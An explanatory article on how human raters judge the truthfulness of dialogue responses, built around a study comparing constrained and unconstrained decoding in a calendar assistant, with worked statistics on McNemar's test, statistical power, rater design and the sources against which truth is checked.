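# How human raters judge whether dialogue responses are truthful, and what their ratings can show

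## What does a dialogue system do, and what are raters asked about its responses?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Developers often evaluate it by asking raters, who may be paid crowdworkers or experts, questions about its responses. A response is what the system says back to the user in one turn. Raters can judge its wording, its fit to the request, and the truth of the information in it. A response can easily be well worded but false, because modern systems write smooth sentences whether or not they have the facts right.

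*The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of writing a calendar assistant's responses by asking raters separate questions about grammar, relevance and truth. The paper comes from Semantic Machines, a Microsoft group that worked on conversational assistants. One method let a language model write anything, while another let the same model choose only among sentences that hand-written rules had derived from the calendar data.

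### From request to response

Task-oriented dialogue systems, such as calendar assistants, help users complete a specific task like booking a flight or looking up a product. Developers used to build them by chaining separate components for interpreting the request, tracking the conversation and writing the reply. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle, 2026) describes the move since then to single large language models, which write fluently but often get facts wrong when they rely only on their training.

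A dialogue system can't answer questions about a user's calendar from training alone, because the answers are in the user's own data. In *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, Bufe, Burkett and colleagues (2020) therefore designed an assistant that translates each request into a short program. If the user asks when the next retreat is, the program looks for a future event named "retreat" and takes its start time. The program runs on the calendar and returns 9 am on April 27. A separate component then turns that value into a sentence: "It starts on April 27 at 9 am."

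The assistant also keeps a record of the computation, which Bufe and colleagues call a dataflow graph. Each function call in the program is a node that holds the value the call returned. If the user then asks what day of the week that is, the next program can refer to the start time already in the graph. The group also released SMCalFlow, a dataset of about 40,000 English dialogues about calendars, places, people and weather. Each request comes with a program that carries it out.

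An error can be in the program or in the response that describes what it did. Fang and colleagues give an example in which the program is right but the assistant reports a value from elsewhere in the graph instead of the correct one. In another of their examples, the user asks for a meeting with Sarah Smith, but a speech recognition error leads the assistant to book one with Tara Smith. A response that names Tara Smith accurately describes what the assistant did and gives the user a chance to catch the mistake, whereas a bare confirmation would leave the user thinking the booking was correct.

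Commercial systems now work in much the same way, using general-purpose models. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how an application sends a model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. The model returns a tool call, such as a request for the weather in Paris. The application runs the function and sends back the result, and the model then writes a reply such as "The weather in Paris today is 25C." Raters are judging this last step when they check a response for truth against the data.

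### The gold response and word overlap

Datasets like SMCalFlow store a gold response for each request, which is the response the dataset's makers consider desirable. In the calendar study, an earlier rule-based system produced the gold responses and human experts validated them. An easy way to evaluate a new system is to measure how much the wording of its responses overlaps with that of the gold responses.

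In one exchange from the study, a user asked whether they had any events on "Sunday the 3rd", meaning March 3rd. The gold response was "No, I didn't find any event on March 3rd", but the freely generating model answered "No, I didn't find any event on May 3rd."

The common overlap measures are ROUGE and BLEU. *ROUGE* (2004), a package for scoring machine-written summaries, counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a text shares with summaries by people. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures what share of the short word runs in the output also occur in the reference text. The two sentences about the 3rd have nine words each and differ in one. A hand count, treating "didn't" as one word and ignoring punctuation, puts the false response at 0.89 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, the variant that looks for the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. On BLEU with runs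 of up to four words it gets 0.75. Compare an invented response, "You have nothing scheduled that Sunday." It is true, and it has no word in common with the gold response, so both measures give it zero. (These scores are a calculation from the published sentences; the study gives none for single responses.)

Overlap measures weight every part of a text equally, although a few words often carry most of the meaning. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out that the matching words around a small factual error can outweigh it in the score. The same paper notes that a dataset often has only one reference text, while in dialogue many different replies would be acceptable.

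Trivia questions produce the same pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of automatic methods for detecting false answers, describes a model that answered "23 episodes" when the correct answer was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so by the same kind of hand count the ROUGE-L score is 0.5, above the 0.3 that researchers in this area often use as a pass mark. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied with a full sentence that included the author's name and the correct year, 1813. The stored answer was just "1813", so the correct sentence scores only about 0.15.

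The study also had three people check each of 200 answers. Of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong, the raters found only about 40% to be wrong. The researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and another automatic method disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate, but the result still shows that a low overlap score is weak evidence of a false answer.

Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle build shopping assistants, where a response can match the reference word for word except that it gives a price of $30 instead of $300. So for their final evaluation they dropped BLEU and similar measures and had people judge responses as correct or incorrect, without knowing which system had written them.

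### Three questions about one response

Fang and colleagues divided the judgement of "correct or incorrect" into three questions, so that the answers show what kind of fault a rater has found. For grammaticality, raters answered "has the virtual assistant made any grammar errors?", which they could do from the response alone. For relevance, they answered "has the virtual assistant misunderstood the user's request?", which also required seeing the request. For truthfulness, they used the database and a timestamp to judge whether the assistant had provided any incorrect information. They needed the timestamp to know which date "Sunday the 3rd" refers to. "No" is the good answer to all three questions, and a system's truthfulness score is the percentage of its responses that raters judge to contain no incorrect information.

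The May response has no grammar errors. It is also relevant on a plain reading of the question, since it reports whether there are events on a particular day, which is what the user wanted to know. But the day is wrong, and Fang and colleagues class the response as untruthful. A rater could become suspicious without the database, because May 3rd is a Friday in any year when March 3rd is a Sunday.

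This example is not clear-cut. If the user's calendar were also empty on May 3rd, the sentence would be literally true but would still misinform the user about the day they meant. Some raters might also take the wrong month as a sign that the assistant misunderstood the request, and rate the response lower for relevance.

Evaluations of dialogue have not usually made these distinctions so carefully. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reviewed 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 and found more than 27 different criteria. The most common was "overall quality", used in 40 papers. "Fluency" came next, but in nearly half of those cases the researchers were measuring grammaticality or naturalness. Liang and Li sort the criteria into six named kinds, such as writing quality and the flow of the dialogue, and none of the six is about truth. This is partly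 because the survey covers chatbots for open-ended conversation, which often have no database to check their responses against.

A single overall score would not show that the date in the May response was wrong, because a rater can reward smooth and relevant wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that factual errors lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusals to answer did, and observed that facts take more effort to check than fluency.

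### Unconstrained decoding

How does a model come to write "May" when the date is in March? A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, give the standard formula, in which each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it:

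p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. In unconstrained decoding, the model may produce any words to which it assigns high probability. Language models today usually draw one token at a time at random, according to the probabilities. The calendar study instead used beam search, which builds several candidate texts in parallel. At each step, it extends every candidate with each possible next token and keeps only the few most probable results.

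The model in the calendar study had the program and its correct result in its prompt, the text it receives as input, and had been further trained on thousands of calendar examples. Both make the right month more probable, but no step in the procedure compares the output with the data. "May" and "March" are equally good English before "3rd", and if the model gives "May" the higher probability, the user reads "May".

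### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets a model generate only strings that a given grammar allows. A grammar here is a set of replacement rules that defines which strings are permitted, so it can be far narrower than the grammar of English. Fang and colleagues build a new grammar for every response from the program that has just run and the values it returned.

The system uses hand-written rules, 187 of them for the calendar task, which team members wrote in a matter of hours. Each rule has a label for the kind of phrase it produces, code that tests whether the rule applies to a given node of the dataflow graph, and a template with gaps. One sample rule applies when the program has searched for events on a date. Its code counts the events and selects the first one, and its template reads "I found [number] event [date]. It's [event]." Other rules fill the gaps. For example, one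 checks whether a value in the graph is the month of March and, if so, permits the word "March". Templates can also offer alternatives, such as "didn't find any" or "found no".

The software starts at the node that holds the program's final result and looks for rules that can produce a whole sentence about it. Every gap in their templates calls for further rules, and the process goes on until there is at least one way to fill each gap. For the question about Sunday the 3rd, a much simplified grammar might look like this:

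- Sentence: "No, I" + Finding + "on" + Date
- Finding: "didn't find any event" or "found no events"
- Date: "March 3rd" or "Sunday"

This toy grammar permits four responses. Real ones can permit a great many more, because the choices multiply.

The language model then picks among the permitted responses by a modified beam search. As before, the search extends each partial text by one token, but it discards any extension that cannot begin a permitted response. It keeps the most probable of the rest, up to five in these experiments. A parsing algorithm determines which tokens are allowed next, so the software never has to list all the permitted responses.

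Suppose the text so far is "No, I didn't find any event on", and the model gives "May" a probability of 0.5, "March" 0.3 and "Sunday" 0.1 (the numbers are made up). Unconstrained decoding favours "May". The toy grammar permits no response that continues with "May", so the search drops it regardless of its probability, and "March" scores highest among the remaining words. After "March", the grammar permits only "3rd".

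Fang and colleagues took this search method from Shin and colleagues, who had used it at the start of the process, to turn users' requests into a restricted form of English that software can convert into programs. Shin and colleagues used the same grammar for every request in a task. Today developers use constrained decoding mainly to produce well-formed code, database queries and JSON, a common format for exchanging data. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents software for this purpose, describes the basic operation as giving a probability of zero to tokens that would break the grammar. A decoder can still keep extending a text that has a possible valid ending without ever reaching one. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out that the decoder may run out of its token budget first, and they add estimates of how far each partial text is from a valid ending.

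This ordinary use has little to do with truth. A grammar for JSON ensures that the brackets and commas are in the right places, but it permits a wrong date in the right format. The strict mode in OpenAI's guide makes the model's tool calls follow a fixed format, but the sentence that reaches the user is free text. The calendar grammars also restrict which values can appear, because the rules build them from the data. For example, the toy grammar above omits "May" because no relevant node in the graph has May as its value.

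The argument that responses are truthful starts with the smallest phrases. Some rules accurately copy a value, such as a number or a name. A larger template makes a true statement if its fixed words suit the computation and accurate phrases fill its gaps. If every rule meets that condition, every complete response is true, whichever alternatives the model picks. Fang and colleagues state that the rules must faithfully describe the nodes they apply to. A careless rule would put a false sentence into the grammar, and the search could not remove it. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the program itself. If the program wrongly books Tara Smith, the grammar produces true sentences about the wrong meeting.

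A true response can still be bad English. The sample rule for finding events doesn't check whether there is more than one, so it can produce "I found 2 event on Monday", followed by a sentence that names only the first event. Another template can produce "The product meeting on Monday starts on Monday" if the grammar allows the assistant to identify a meeting by its date. More specialised rules could prevent such results, but the larger collection would be harder to maintain. Fang and colleagues prefer to leave the wording to the language model, which has been trained on enough English to rank "2 events" above "2 event". However, the model can produce the plural only where someone has written a rule that permits it.

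## How was the three-question evaluation run, and what did it find?

Fang and colleagues collected ratings of four responses to each of 297 requests. They drew the requests at random from the 1,041 examples in their validation set, a part of the calendar data not used to train the language model. The set contained only requests for which the hand-written rules could produce the gold response.

Two of the four responses came from the same language model, one with unconstrained decoding and one with constrained decoding. The model, CodeT5-base, has 220 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. The third was the gold response, which shows roughly the highest score to expect from a system. The fourth came from random sampling, in which software picks one of the responses the grammar permits, without using a language model. This shows how well the hand-written rules do by themselves.

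### The questions and the raters

For every response, raters answered the three questions about grammar errors, misunderstood requests and incorrect information. The grammar question also allowed the answer "yes but understandable", which counts against the response as much as a plain "yes".

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They needed an approval rate above 80% on their past work and at least 100 completed annotations. Neither requirement tests whether someone can check a sentence against a calendar database. They were paid $0.15 per judgement for all three questions, although checking a database takes longer than spotting a grammar error.

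Three workers answered each question about each response. If every answer counts as one judgement, the whole evaluation took 297 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 10,692 judgements and cost about $1,600 before Amazon's fees. (This is a calculation from the published rates; the paper gives no total.)

A response passes a question if most raters answer "no", and a system's score is the percentage of its 297 responses that pass. One dissenting rater therefore does not change the score. This matters most for truthfulness, where all three raters agreed on only 71% to 80% of responses, depending on the system.

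### The scores

The table gives the percentage of responses that passed each question, with the number that failed in brackets.

| System | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the grammar | 62.3 (112) | 90.9 (27) | 92.3 (23) |
| Unconstrained decoding | 98.7 (4) | 93.3 (20) | 82.2 (53) |
| Constrained decoding | 99.0 (3) | 96.6 (10) | 91.6 (25) |
| Gold responses | 99.0 (3) | 98.0 (6) | 92.3 (23) |

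Fang and colleagues publish only percentages, but these determine the counts, because one response out of 297 is about a third of a percentage point and each percentage fits just one whole number. For the gold responses, they mention four grammar failures in the text, but their figure of 99.0% implies three.

The unconstrained system failed on truthfulness for 53 requests, more than one in six. Its errors tend to be hard to notice. When one user asked about an event the next day, the unconstrained response followed the gold wording almost exactly but gave the time as 5:00 to 5:30 PM instead of 4:00 to 4:30 PM. Constrained decoding cut the failures to 25.

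The random sampling results help explain this improvement. Responses picked at random from the grammar's permitted responses were as truthful as the gold responses, but their grammar score was only 62.3%. Letting the language model choose among the permitted responses raised that score to 99.0% and left truthfulness almost unchanged. Letting the model write freely kept the grammar score at 98.7% but lowered truthfulness by about ten points. As the designers intended, the rules kept the responses truthful while the model made them grammatical.

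The differences in relevance are smaller. Random sampling did worst, which Fang and colleagues attribute to generic responses that leave out information the user would want.

No system scored 100% on truthfulness, not even the gold responses that experts had approved. Many of the failures came from faulty data and rater mistakes, so a score of 91.6% does not mean that 8.4% of the constrained responses were false.

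### What the automatic measures would have shown

Fang and colleagues also compared each system's responses with the gold responses automatically, this time on the full validation set. BERTScore, in the table below, uses a neural network to compare words by meaning, so synonyms count as partial matches. The last two columns give the share of requests for which the system's top response, or any of its top five, exactly matched the gold response.

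| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Exact match, top 1 | Exact match, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the grammar | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Unconstrained decoding | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Constrained decoding | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The constrained system is 0.03 ahead on BLEU, 0.01 behind on ROUGE-L and 0.02 behind on BERTScore. A developer who looked only at these three measures would have little reason to prefer either decoder and would not know that one made false statements far more often. Random sampling scores far below unconstrained decoding on these measures, although its truthfulness score is ten points higher.

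Exact match favours the constrained system by 0.09 for the top response, but it penalises a harmless rewording as much as a false date. About 53% of the unconstrained system's responses differed from the gold response, while raters found incorrect information in about 18%.

This limits what can be learned from the experiments in which the researchers varied the training data and the prompt, because those used only automatic measures and nobody rated the responses for truthfulness. In one, the researchers trained the model on 3% of the data (268 examples). Constrained decoding then scored 0.73 on BLEU, against 0.77 for unconstrained decoding with all the training data, and Fang and colleagues describe the two as on par. In another, they removed the program's result from the model's prompt. The BLEU score of unconstrained decoding fell from 0.77 to 0.58, while that of constrained decoding fell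 only from 0.80 to 0.78, because the rules can still get the result by running the program.

### McNemar's test

A different sample of 297 requests would have produced somewhat different scores. For a single score p from n responses, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 82.2% ± 4.4 points for unconstrained decoding and 91.6% ± 3.2 points for constrained decoding.

A direct comparison can use more information, because both systems responded to the same requests. The standard method for paired yes/no results like these is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test compares the systems using only the requests that one passed and the other failed, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Requests on which both passed or both failed give no reason to prefer one system. One discordant pair is the question about "Sunday the 3rd",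 where only the unconstrained system got the month wrong.

Let b be the number of requests on which only the first system fails, and c the number on which only the second fails. If the two systems are equally good, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and b and c should be about equal. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. The standard version approximates them with a formula:

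χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant.

The standard and exact versions can disagree near the threshold. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) discuss a study of 161 cancer patients before and after treatment. Six patients had a complete response only before treatment, and 16 only after. The standard version gives p = 0.033 and the exact version gives p = 0.053. Fagerland and colleagues also compared the tests across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and up to 100 pairs each. The exact version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, but the test was so strict that it often missed real differences. The standard version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never rose above 5.4%. They recommend a compromise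 called the mid-p test, which subtracts part of the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value.

Fang and colleagues used McNemar's test but don't report which version they used or the values of b and c. The published totals still limit the possible p-values, because the difference between b and c equals the difference between the two systems' failure counts, and only the number of shared failures is unknown. The p-values below are calculated from these totals, using the exact version of the test unless otherwise noted, and assume that the 297 requests are independent.

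### Is the gain in truthfulness real?

The unconstrained system failed on 53 requests and the constrained system on 25. If they never failed on the same request, there are 78 discordant pairs, and only the unconstrained system failed in 53 of them. The formula then gives χ² = 28²/78 = 10.05 and p = 0.0015, and the exact version gives p = 0.002.

This is the least favourable case for constrained decoding, because each shared failure removes one request from each side. The lead stays at 28 while the number of discordant pairs shrinks, so the split becomes more lopsided. At the other extreme, the unconstrained system would also have failed on all 25 requests that the constrained system failed on, leaving 28 discordant pairs, all against the unconstrained system. The chance of a fair coin landing the same way 28 times in a row is less than one in 100 million.

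So the gain is statistically significant at the usual threshold however the failures line up. Its size is less certain. The 95% margin for a difference between paired scores is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If no failures were shared, the gain of 9.4 points has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 3.7 to 15.2 points. If as many failures as possible were shared, the range narrows to 6.1 to 12.8 points.

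Fang and colleagues used a much stricter threshold of p < 10⁻⁴ in their results table. Under both the standard and exact versions of the test, the gain meets that threshold only if the two systems failed on at least 14 of the same requests. If they failed independently, they would share four or five failures. More overlap is likely, though, because the two systems sometimes produce the same response and a faulty calendar record can make any response look wrong.

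### Is the gain in relevance real?

The paper's text reports that constrained decoding achieves "significantly better scores on exact match, truthfulness, and even relevance". The relevance totals don't support the claim about relevance at the results table's threshold of 10⁻⁴. The unconstrained system failed on 20 requests and the constrained system on 10. If no request failed under both systems, the comparison is 20 failures to 10, and p is 0.10. If all ten of the constrained system's failures were also failures for the unconstrained system, the requests that only one system failed split 10 to 0, and p is 0.002. Even in this best case, p is about 20 times the threshold.

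The bold type in the table fits this calculation better than the text does. Fang and colleagues use bold for the best score in each column and for any score not significantly worse than the best. In the relevance column, 93.3, 96.6 and 98.0 are all bold, so unconstrained decoding was not significantly worse than even the gold responses. In the truthfulness column, the only score not in bold is the 82.2 for unconstrained decoding.

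The text may be using "significantly" in a looser sense, or with the usual threshold of 0.05. The relevance gain would be significant at 0.05 on the exact version of the test if the systems shared at least five failures. If they shared four, the split would be 16 to 6, the same as among the cancer patients, and whether the gain was significant would depend on the version of the test. Without the paired results, we can say only that constrained decoding scored 3.4 points higher on relevance and that the evidence for a real difference is much weaker than for truthfulness.

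A strict threshold also makes it easier for a score to be shown in bold. The unconstrained system had 20 relevance failures and the gold responses had 6, so p is between about 0.0001 and 0.009. Most researchers would call that difference significant, but the table presents the two scores as equivalent.

### Are the constrained responses as truthful as the gold responses?

Fang and colleagues conclude that the constrained responses are very close in quality to the gold responses. On truthfulness, 25 constrained responses and 23 gold responses failed. The p-value for this difference is at least 0.5 no matter how many of the failures occurred on the same dialogues, so the ratings give no evidence that either set is more truthful.

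This doesn't show that they are equally good. The scores differ by 0.7 points, and if the two sets shared no failures, the margin of error on that difference is 4.6 points. The constrained system could then be as much as 5.2 points less truthful than the gold responses or 3.9 points more truthful. If they shared as many failures as possible, the margin would be only 0.9 points. Publishing the number of shared failures would show which margin is closer to the correct one.

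To claim that two systems are equally truthful, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then collect enough ratings to rule it out. They would need about 960 requests to rule out a difference of 2 percentage points if exactly one of the two systems failed on 10% of requests.

### How many requests does a comparison need?

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. Power rises with the number of requests and the size of the difference, and falls as the share of discordant pairs grows.

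Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, work through an example with 500 test items. They suppose that a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one and that the two have the same outcome on 90% of items, so the new model alone is right on 6% of items and the old model alone on 4%. They simulate many such experiments and apply McNemar's test to each. The test detects the improvement in only about a quarter of the experiments, compared with nearly 80% when each experiment has 2,000 items.

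A formula gives similar answers without a simulation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, derives the number of items from the size of the difference and the variance of the paired results. For pass/fail ratings, with a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, it comes to

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the two scores and d is the share of discordant pairs, both as fractions. The table gives the formula's rounded results for some plausible cases.

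| Real difference between the systems | Requests needed if 10% of pairs are discordant | Requests needed if 20% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |

Halving the difference between two systems roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it, so large differences can be detected with few requests. In a smaller study by Fang and colleagues on another dataset, the constrained system passed all 100 truthfulness checks and a competing system passed 89. Because the constrained system failed none, all 11 disagreements between the two systems favor it, which gives p = 0.001.

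The share of discordant pairs matters as much as the number of requests. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of answering questions about videos, includes a case where a gain of 3.0 points was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The methods behind the smaller gain disagreed on far fewer questions, so chance was less likely to produce a gain that large.

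By the same reasoning, a sample of 297 requests has 80% power to detect a difference of about 5 points at the 0.05 threshold if 10% of pairs are discordant. At the calendar study's threshold of 10⁻⁴, the difference would have to be almost 9 points for the same power. The study was therefore well suited to finding a large gap in truthfulness but had little chance of confirming a 3- or 4-point gain in relevance.

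Researchers should calculate power before they collect ratings, using a difference they would care about and the share of discordant pairs from a pilot study. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because the result only restates the p-value. They also point out that significant differences found in small experiments tend to be too large, because only an unusually large observed difference can reach significance. In their example with 500 items, the significant differences are on average 1.9 times the true difference.

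Many standard sample-size calculators assume that the two systems responded to different requests, which usually makes the required sample too large. In 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, Kotawala found that a paired formula, which accounts for both systems responding to the same requests, typically required less than half as many items as an unpaired one. But a common shortcut for adapting an unpaired calculator makes the sample too small. In one example, it gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

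Human evaluations are often too small to detect the differences that interest researchers. Card and colleagues found that 69% of the rating-scale experiments they examined from a 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer. They estimate that the most common design, with 100 items and three raters each, can usually detect only very large differences, of at least a fifth of the rating scale. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for summaries. When two systems differed by 1 to 2 points on an automatic measure, human ratings of 100 summaries had about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and ratings of 500 had about a 50% chance.

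Practice has not improved much since. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Very few of the papers used a power analysis to choose the sample size or reported statistical confidence.

### More requests or more raters?

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per response leaves money for fewer requests. Comparing just the two decoders on truthfulness, with three ratings per response, takes 1,782 judgements for 297 requests and costs about $270 at the calendar study's rate. The same money would cover 891 requests if each response were rated once. If 10% of pairs were still discordant, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect would fall from about 5 points to 3.

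That is too optimistic, because single ratings contain more mistakes. Some of these mistakes would create discordant pairs where the systems had done equally well. If the share of discordant pairs doubled to 20%, the smallest detectable difference would be about 4 points, still smaller than with three ratings. But mistakes can also shrink the measured gap between the systems, and if raters made enough of them, single ratings could lose their advantage.

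Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages. They repeatedly simulated small evaluations and checked whether each pair of simulations ranked the translation systems consistently. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating more items once each. But their raters were professional translators, and the researchers warn that other kinds of evaluation may have different amounts of noise. Crowdworkers who must look up facts in a database may need more checking.

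Whether it is better to collect more items or more ratings per item also depends on how the researchers summarise the ratings. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more ratings per item worked better for a measure of average error, while more items worked better for a measure that counts how often each model wins. McNemar's test is closer to the second measure, since it counts the requests on which one system does better.

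The number of different raters also matters. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulates evaluations with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, varying the total number of raters from 3 to 75. Statistical power drops sharply when only a few people do all the rating, because each person's habits then affect a large part of the data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses that ignore these habits make results look more certain than they are. When the analysis accounted for them, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. One of these datasets deals with toxic language, where people can reasonably disagree. Checking a date against a calendar should leave less room for personal judgement, so truthfulness ratings may need fewer people.

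Riley and colleagues also recommend having the same rater judge every system's response to a given input, and dividing the work equally among raters. A strict rater then lowers the scores of every system instead of only one. Fang and colleagues don't report how many workers took part or whether the same three people judged all four responses to a request. If different people judged them, some of the discordant pairs come from differences between raters rather than between responses.

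## What is a response checked against when raters call it truthful?

The raters in the calendar study judged truthfulness by checking responses against a calendar database and a timestamp. Raters in other studies use a web page, a stored answer or their own internet search, and a response that passes one of these checks can fail another.

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) sorts evaluation criteria by what a system's output must be compared with. Raters need only the output to find spelling mistakes, but they also need the input to decide whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. For other criteria, they compare the output with a target output, such as a gold response. The remaining criteria require something outside the system, such as a database, a style guide or a person trying to complete a task. Within each group,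 QCET also separates the form of a text from its content, and criteria based on countable errors from looser ones such as fluency.

### Names and questions

Researchers need a scheme like this because they often use one name for several things. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations from the main language generation conferences between 2000 and 2019 in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*. They found 204 names for criteria, which they reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability and combinations of the two. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. For 311 of the 478 evaluations, the paper didn't give the question raters answered.

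The number 71 is partly a matter of judgement. In trials before the final round, the researchers often disagreed about which criterion a paper had used. Their agreement never rose above 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Belz, Mille and Thomson's *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (2025) extends this work to 114 criteria from 933 evaluations. When a paper's name for a criterion, its definition and its question to raters don't match, QCET classifies the criterion by the question, because that is what raters answered. For example, one team reported "naturalness" scores after asking whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, which Belz and colleagues classify as native speaker likeness. A native speaker could say "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but it would not be natural in the middle of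 cooking instructions.

In the calendar study, the grammar question matches its label. Raters look for errors of form and need only the response to find them, so the question measures what QCET calls Grammaticality.

The relevance question doesn't match as well. QCET's Relevance to Input typically covers whether a response is on topic, but Fang and colleagues asked whether the assistant had misunderstood the request. A response that confirms a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith is on topic but shows a misunderstanding. The nearest QCET criterion is probably Consistency with Input, which covers contradictions between the output and some aspect of the input. The constrained system's 96.6% for relevance is therefore the share of responses in which most raters saw no misunderstanding. It isn't directly comparable with relevance scores from studies that asked whether responses were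 on topic.

### Two kinds of truth

QCET has two criteria for truth. For Factual Truth, raters look for statements that are untrue in the real world. They follow some procedure for finding out the facts, and may have to resolve contradictions between sources. For Relative Factual Accuracy, raters look for statements that are untrue according to one given source, and they accept whatever that source states. The source can be a work of fiction, so "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is accurate relative to Conan Doyle's stories, although Holmes never existed.

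The calendar study measured the second kind, since raters had to judge "using the database and timestamp". If a user forgot to enter Friday's doctor's appointment, the response "You have nothing on Friday" counts as truthful, even though the user may miss the appointment. This limit is reasonable because neither the assistant nor the raters could have known about the appointment, and it gives crowdworkers a definite place to look.

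Without the database, raters could easily miss an error. One user in the study asked about events "last March". The gold response named an event called "Dancing in Athenny" on March 17, 2019, from 4:00 to 4:30 PM. The unconstrained system gave the right date but called the event "Erin Go Bragh" and put it an hour later. An Irish slogan is a plausible title for an event on St Patrick's Day, so a rater would have to check the calendar to know that it is wrong.

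### Five possible sources of truth

An invented example shows how much the choice of source can matter. A user asks, "When is my dentist appointment?" The calendar has it on Tuesday at 10 am, but the clinic has moved it to Thursday at 10 am and sent an email that the user hasn't read. The assistant's program finds the wrong event, a daughter's check-up on Monday at 3 pm. Someone wrote the gold response from the calendar, so it gives Tuesday. The table shows how raters would judge three possible responses.

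| Source of truth | "Monday at 3 pm" | "Tuesday at 10 am" | "Thursday at 10 am" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's result | True | False | False |
| The calendar database | False | True | False |
| The gold response | False | True | False |
| The clinic's email | False | False | True |
| The world | False | False | True |

Each response is true according to at least one source. To test only the component that words the responses, a developer should compare them with the program's result. Comparing them with the calendar also tests whether the program looked up the right event. Only a check against the world, or against an email that happens to be correct, shows whether the user will arrive at the right time.

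Checking a response against the world usually takes the most work. Belz and colleagues cite Thomson and Reiter's evaluation of computer-written sports reports as an example of Factual Truth. Raters in that evaluation used open web search to establish what was true. If a response is about a private calendar, raters may have nothing to search.

The source also affects where a criterion belongs in QCET. If a system is given a table to describe, checking its response against the table compares the response with the input. The calendar model received only the program and its result, so the full database was an external source. A response could repeat its input accurately and still be false according to the calendar.

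### Documents and the "according to" test

Many assistants answer from documents rather than databases. For instance, an assistant might use a restaurant's website to tell a guest whether dogs are allowed. In *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022) explain that such a response should not alter the document's information or add anything a reader can't immediately verify.

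Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turn this requirement into a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies a source with the sentence.
2. The sentence is understandable in its context.
3. Written out in full, it is a statement that people can understand on its own once they know the time of speaking.
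4. A typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "according to the source", the full statement holds.

The third condition exists because conversational responses leave much unsaid. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system responds, "he was 25 years old". In full, this means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives Harrison's birth date as February 25, 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so a rater can work out the age and accept the statement.

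The same method works for a calendar assistant. "It starts on April 27 at 9 am" becomes "The next retreat starts on April 27 at 9 am", and the rater needs to know when the conversation took place to tell which retreat is next. The test doesn't apply to questions and commands because they don't state anything.

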